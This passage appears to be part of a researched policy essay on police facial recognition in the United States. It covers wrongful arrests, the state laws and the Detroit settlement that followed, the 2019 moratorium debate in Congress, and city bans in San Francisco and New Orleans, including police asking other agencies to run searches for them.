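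*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, supports treating the technology as a valuable investigative tool if authorities validate and regulate it properly. But it warns that accurate algorithms are not enough, and says researchers must also evaluate users' manipulation of images.

### Wrongful arrests and the rules that followed

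The arrest of Robert Williams shows how several weak steps in an investigation can combine. Detroit police investigating a store theft had a poor-quality video in which a shadow obscured the thief's face. A search matched the image to Williams. Police then showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who had not seen the theft, and asked the employee to choose from a set of photos. The employee chose Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020 without checking his alibi. The police chief later called the investigation "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

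The employee's choice added almost no evidence. The software had already selected Williams because he looked like the person in the blurred video, and someone who knows the thief only from that video can do little more than repeat the software's comparison. A real eyewitness does add evidence, but may also choose a lookalike.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules, and a federal court can enforce the changes for four years. Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because a witness picked the person from a line-up that directly followed such a result. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before holding such a line-up. The city also agreed to review cases back to 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

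The false arrest of Trevis Williams in New York, which became public in 2025, shows why the rule on line-ups matters. Under New York's policy, a match was already only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Police put Williams's photo in a line-up, and the victim picked it out. But he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described. Under Detroit's rule, police would have needed other evidence before showing the victim his photo, and his height and weight would have been evidence that he was the wrong man.

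A mistake can cause severe harm even when it is eventually discovered. In a case the Federation of American Scientists described in 2026, police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills while in jail and lost her home.

Virginia and Maryland have passed laws to address these risks. In 2021, Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition without specific permission from the legislature. In 2022, it replaced this near-ban with a law that allowed searches for a list of purposes, including identifying someone police reasonably suspected of a crime. Maryland's 2024 law restricts searches in criminal investigations mainly to a list of serious offences.

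Maryland's law is much stronger on disclosure. Prosecutors must tell the defence that police used face recognition, name the system, describe the databases, and hand over the results that led to further investigation. These rules would have given Lynch a better claim to the candidate list, although the statute does not clearly require prosecutors to disclose every edit to a probe photo. Virginia's 2022 law required agencies to keep records that could support disclosure, but did not expressly require anyone to tell the defendant. Washington's 2020 law requires notice before trial.

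Both states also limited how police can use a match. In Maryland, a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and police also need independently obtained evidence. Maryland's law also bans searches with sketches and forbids police to tell a witness before a line-up that the software picked out a suspect, two changes Garvie had recommended in 2019. Virginia's 2022 law barred police from including a match in an affidavit for an arrest or search warrant, though a defendant could still use one as evidence of innocence.

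Virginia's rule could have the perverse effect of hiding from a judge that police used software to identify the suspect, because an officer who cannot mention the match may rely on the witness who confirmed it. Maryland's rule avoids this, but it leaves room to argue that a witness's choice from a line-up counts as independent evidence. If it counts, the law would not have prevented an arrest like that of Trevis Williams. Detroit's settlement addresses this problem more directly than either statute.

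Only Virginia set a numerical standard for accuracy. Its 2022 law required an approved algorithm to have a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. This went further than the 2016 recommendations, which encouraged agencies to set their own targets. But the true positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database, not how often it suggests an innocent person. That second error is the one behind wrongful arrests, and it varies most by race in NIST's tests. A system could also pass with clear photos and still perform badly on a dark, blurred image like the one that led Detroit police to Robert Williams.

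## The 2019 call for a moratorium, and the city bans

The rules in Virginia, Maryland and Detroit all came after 2019. In spring 2019, no state had adopted anything like the 2016 model law, and police were still running searches. In *America Under Watch*, Garvie and Moy (2019) asked federal, state and local governments to halt all police use of face recognition, and wrote that places that banned it outright were "amply justified".

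The 2016 proposals had already included a halt to searches of licence photos and optional wording for two bans. But if a legislature ignored the model law, police could keep searching, whereas the wider moratorium would make them stop until supporters of the technology persuaded lawmakers to let them start again.

### Detroit, Chicago and the reasons for stopping

Garvie and Moy's main new evidence concerned real-time face surveillance. In July 2017 Detroit bought a system from DataWorks Plus, a face recognition company, under a three-year contract worth $1,045,843.20. The city had asked for software that could scan at least 100 live video feeds at once, and the system would compare the faces with 500,000 mug shots. The price also covered ordinary search software and a mobile app for officers.

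The video was to come from Project Green Light, in which businesses pay for cameras that police can watch and get faster responses to emergency calls in return. The project began with places open late at night, such as gas stations and liquor stores. By April 2019 it had more than 500 locations, including 11 churches, eight schools and at least 15 clinics. Identifying people as they enter a church or an addiction clinic reveals something about their beliefs or health. Detroit's policy forbade searches based solely on religious or political activity, but let police connect the software to any live video, including footage from drones and body cameras. The agreements businesses signed did not mention face recognition.

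Chicago had a larger camera network. According to DataWorks Plus, its software let the city choose among nearly 20,000 cameras and scan for people on a watchlist. In a letter of 10 November 2016, Chicago police denied using face recognition in real time. On the same day, the company agreed to maintain the real-time software. Garvie and Moy concluded that the system was probably operational, even if police weren't using it. This is a reasonable reading, though the fullest description of the system came from the company's bid to sell a similar one to Detroit, which gave it a motive to exaggerate.

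Other projects were less advanced. Orlando was testing whether Amazon's software could find police employees, at first on eight cameras. A trial on New York's bridges and tunnels had reportedly failed to detect a single driver's face. These trials are poor evidence that live scanning was about to spread nationwide, but they show that agencies were trying it before they had rules. Orlando, for example, planned to write its policy after the trial ended.

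Detroit's police chief, James Craig, read a draft and accused Garvie of "unsupported speculation" in a letter published by Deadline Detroit. Craig wrote that staff watched the camera feeds live, but submitted a still image for face recognition only if they had reasonable suspicion that the person shown had committed a crime. He was right that Garvie and Moy had not shown that Detroit scanned live video. They had found that the city had bought software for live scanning and that a policy permitted the practice. Craig did not explain why the city had bought the software if police had no plans to use it. Garvie told Congress eight days later that Detroit "did not deny that they were using it", which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

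Garvie and Moy also cited harms that had come to light since 2016. Police in Baltimore County had used face recognition during the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man, after his arrest. Geofeedia, a company that monitored social media for police, said officers had used the technology on photos posted online to find people with outstanding warrants, and had arrested them "directly from the crowd". The warrants may have justified the arrests, but police had to identify protesters to learn who had one. The model law would have forbidden such searches unless police already suspected the person of a crime.

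In another case, Sri Lankan police wrongly identified a Brown University student as a suspect in the country's 2019 Easter bombings, and the student then received death threats. The case shows how much harm a false match can do, but because the mistake was made in Sri Lanka, it is weak evidence about American policing. Garvie and Moy's last reason was new research on racial and gender bias, which soon became a point of dispute.

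### Garvie's testimony

Garvie made the case for a moratorium to the House Oversight Committee on 22 May 2019, beginning with the Fourth Amendment. Police cannot secretly fingerprint a crowd from across the street, or walk through it demanding everyone's driver's licence, but face recognition lets them identify people from a distance without their knowledge. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had limited police access to records of where a person's phone had been. Garvie argued that a network of cameras could track people in the same way.

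She then turned to the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech and association. People who expect police to identify everyone at a protest may stay home. A working group that included the FBI had acknowledged this risk in 2011.

These arguments are strongest against live scanning. A single search with a shoplifter's photo doesn't record anyone's movements or identify the people in a crowd, so a moratorium on all police use needed further reasons.

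Garvie said that errors would fall mainly on African Americans. San Diego police had used face recognition up to two and a half times as often on African Americans as on anyone else. She also repeated her 2016 points about mug shot databases and accuracy. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, it would produce more false matches for a group that police search for more often and that has more members in the database.

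Garvie's other reason was due process. Police submitted altered photos and sketches, sometimes arrested people based on a search alone, and often didn't tell defendants about the search. A moratorium was therefore "both appropriate and necessary".

Garvie said police might be able to use facial recognition again if lawmakers could write rules that separated acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Asked for an example, she said some communities might let police identify a person in custody if they had probable cause and fingerprinting had failed. San Francisco had just decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, and she thought elected legislatures should make that choice rather than police. But she told Justin Amash, a Republican congressman, that even a warrant could not protect bystanders from live scanning, because the software has to scan everyone to find one person.

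### What would end a moratorium

Garvie's proposed moratorium would end once lawmakers had decided which uses to allow and made rules for them. She set no end date or required level of accuracy. A legislature could therefore end it with weak rules, or leave it in place indefinitely by failing to agree.

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted police to stop using facial recognition until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology had matured. She said researchers did not yet know what the thresholds should be. She also wanted more representative tests, since one set of NIST photos was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned. Maine's 2021 law could have met Garvie's condition but not Buolamwini's, because it provided no evidence that the technology worked. Buolamwini did not think accuracy was enough, because police could abuse even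 an accurate system.

Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who separated face surveillance from face recognition, wanted Congress to treat them differently. Congress would ban scanning people without individual suspicion, whether in live or stored video. Police could still search for a particular suspect under a standard Ferguson called "probable cause plus", which would require them to swear to probable cause, limit the collection of other people's faces and document the search. Ferguson's proposal is closer to the 2016 model law than to a moratorium, though it is stricter for mug shots. Ferguson doubted that the standard would slow police down much, since judges can now approve warrants on a tablet.

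IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules* counted four of the five witnesses as supporters of a moratorium, including Ferguson, who wanted one only if Congress failed to regulate.

### Objections

Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives with 40 years in policing, was the witness who resisted. He called San Francisco's ban an understandable overreaction. He thought face recognition could help keep people safe, and blamed much of the trouble on companies that sold it to departments without proper training or policies. Elijah Cummings, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that the product itself was defective and could do great harm.

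By the end of the hearing, Alexander still preferred to avoid a moratorium but had come to accept that Congress should consider a pause if the harms were as serious as the other witnesses believed. Before any pause, he wanted to know what benefits police would lose. This was a fair request, but police were in the best position to answer it, and they had published very little about how often searches solved crimes.

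The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made a fuller case for those benefits in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019). It pointed to police in Fort Worth, Texas, who were searching online for missing children who might be victims of sex trafficking. Live scanning could also warn police if someone who had threatened a shooting arrived at a stadium. ITIF expected the technology to make it practical to investigate small crimes such as package theft. The model law would have ruled out many of those searches even without a moratorium.

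Buolamwini answered that supporters were comparing a promise with poor results. She said that in British police trials of live scanning, more than 90% of alerts pointed to the wrong person. A system that scans thousands of innocent people can produce mostly false alerts while misidentifying very few of them. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often the alerts are wrong.

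ITIF also disputed the evidence of bias. It said critics who cited MIT research were confusing software that guesses traits such as gender with software that identifies people. It also criticised an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mug shots. The ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police. An Amazon executive said the false matches would disappear at 99%.

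The first objection is sound. NIST's tests are better evidence about identification, and they still find large racial differences. The second holds only if police follow Amazon's advice. Garvie told the committee about a case in Washington County, Oregon, where the sheriff's office had been using Amazon's software. Police there charged someone an algorithm had scored at 70%, although it had scored another person at 90%.

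ITIF cited a poll in which only 18% of Americans favoured strict limits on face recognition at the expense of public safety. The question was based on the disputed premise that limits would make people less safe. Without the condition about public safety, support was 26%.

Instead of a moratorium, ITIF proposed more NIST testing, more diverse photos, accuracy standards for systems bought with federal money, and national guidance. Garvie's 2016 recommendations included several of the same ideas. She and ITIF still disagreed, mostly about whether police should keep running facial recognition searches while officials wrote the standards.

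### The federal bills

Republicans and Democrats at the hearing sounded ready to act. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, was troubled that no elected official had approved the FBI's access to state licence photos, and called for a "time out". Cummings expected the committee to produce legislation.

Congress never imposed a moratorium. In June 2020 Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress expressly authorised it, and withheld some grants from state and local governments that did not adopt a similar halt. Garvie had told the committee that federal grants paid for most state and local systems, so the grant provision could have affected many police departments. Supporters reintroduced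 the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it did not pass. Markey's bill of September 2026 is another attempt to stop government use.

### San Francisco's ban and those that followed

On 14 May 2019, two days before *America Under Watch* appeared, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*.

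The ban is wider than Garvie's moratorium in that it covers all 53 city departments, not only the police. Businesses and residents can still use the technology, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, and a city has no power over federal agencies. The city had to amend the ban in December 2019 because some of its own devices had face recognition built in. Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition* explains that employees could keep the devices but not use that feature.

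San Francisco's ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Lawmakers would have to vote before police could resume using facial recognition under either the ban or Garvie's moratorium, so this difference is fairly minor. The main difference is that lawmakers who pass a moratorium commit to considering rules, while those who pass a ban treat the question as settled.

San Francisco police had tested face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed, so the city's early experience provides little evidence of what a department loses by stopping.

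Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a ban later in 2019, as did Oakland and Berkeley in California. Boston followed in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by also banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

### Searches by other agencies

Police in a city that bans facial recognition searches may still be able to have a neighbouring department run them. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and described how widely available the technology remained. For example, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI posted photos of rioters, and the Miami police assigned two detectives to search for them with the department's own app.

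San Francisco police asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times, according to a May 2024 *Washington Post* investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. Police in Austin, Texas, had done the same far more often despite their own city's ban, according to SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024).

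SFist also reported that San Francisco's searches had been fruitless. But i360Gov's *San Francisco police use banned tech to build gun case* describes an earlier prosecution that relied partly on another agency's search, so at least one search seems to have helped police.

Secure Justice, a non-profit group, sued San Francisco in July 2024. By then police had admitted getting around the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Police run thousands of searches a month on the Florida system. The true figure for San Francisco may be higher than six, because some workarounds don't involve a request that could later be found. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said officers circulated "be on the lookout" flyers with a suspect's photo. Another department could then run a search without being asked. Even so,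 the ban has probably made searches much rarer.

San Francisco's ban may also have protected protesters. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with stopping police from scanning the faces of people who marched in 2020. Police watched those marches through a network of private cameras without the approval that the city's surveillance law required. The ACLU's account mentions no sign that police also scanned faces, though a department that broke one part of the law might have broken another.

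San Francisco voters loosened the city's surveillance rules in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. Kennedy (2024) writes in *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* that the measure lets police use face-scanning cameras and drones without prior approval from the Board of Supervisors, which would leave little of the ban on police use. But accounts of the lawsuit filed four months later still describe face recognition as banned, so Proposition E probably did not repeal the ban.

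### New Orleans

New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020) reports that the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, compared the software to publishing a suspect's photo and asking for tips, since members of the public also name innocent people. The comparison is fair with regard to errors, but unlike a public appeal, a face recognition search can remain secret, as it had in New Orleans.

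The New Orleans ban lasted less than two years. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent offences (POLICE Magazine, 2022). Virginia replaced its near-ban the same year. A second New Orleans ordinance, in August, originally required a judge or magistrate to approve each request. *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (The Lens, 2022) reports that the council dropped this requirement after judges objected that they did not know enough about the technology. Their objection is a problem for the 2016 model law, which relied on judges to control the riskiest searches.

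The ACLU of Louisiana said that even the looser rules did not allow live scanning. But Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, had been scanning faces in the city since 2022 and sending live alerts to officers' phones when its cameras detected a match. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 amid questions about their legality, and the *Washington Post* revealed the system the next month. The ACLU's advocacy director told Michigan Public (2025) that the arrangement had broken the city's ordinance.

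Garvie and Moy warned in 2019 about systems that cities bought. In New Orleans, homes and businesses hosted the cameras and a private group ran the software, so the city got live surveillance without buying a system. Agaro (2025) reported more than 200 face recognition cameras there in *Project Dystopia*. A ban like San Francisco's would forbid police to use the alerts but would not stop a private group from scanning people. A ban on private use like Portland's would cover at least the cameras inside businesses open to the public.

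Kirkpatrick asked the council to make the alerts legal, saying police had seen the benefit of immediate warnings. According to Bolts, the proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first US city with a formal programme of live face surveillance. The council put off the vote several times over the summer. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported another delay that September.

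Project NOLA's network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. On 31 August, New Orleans's leaders announced that they would not apply for a federal grant for high-tech policing. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No"* that the grant would have required the city to help with deportations. The decision did not affect Project NOLA, whose customers pay for their own cameras.
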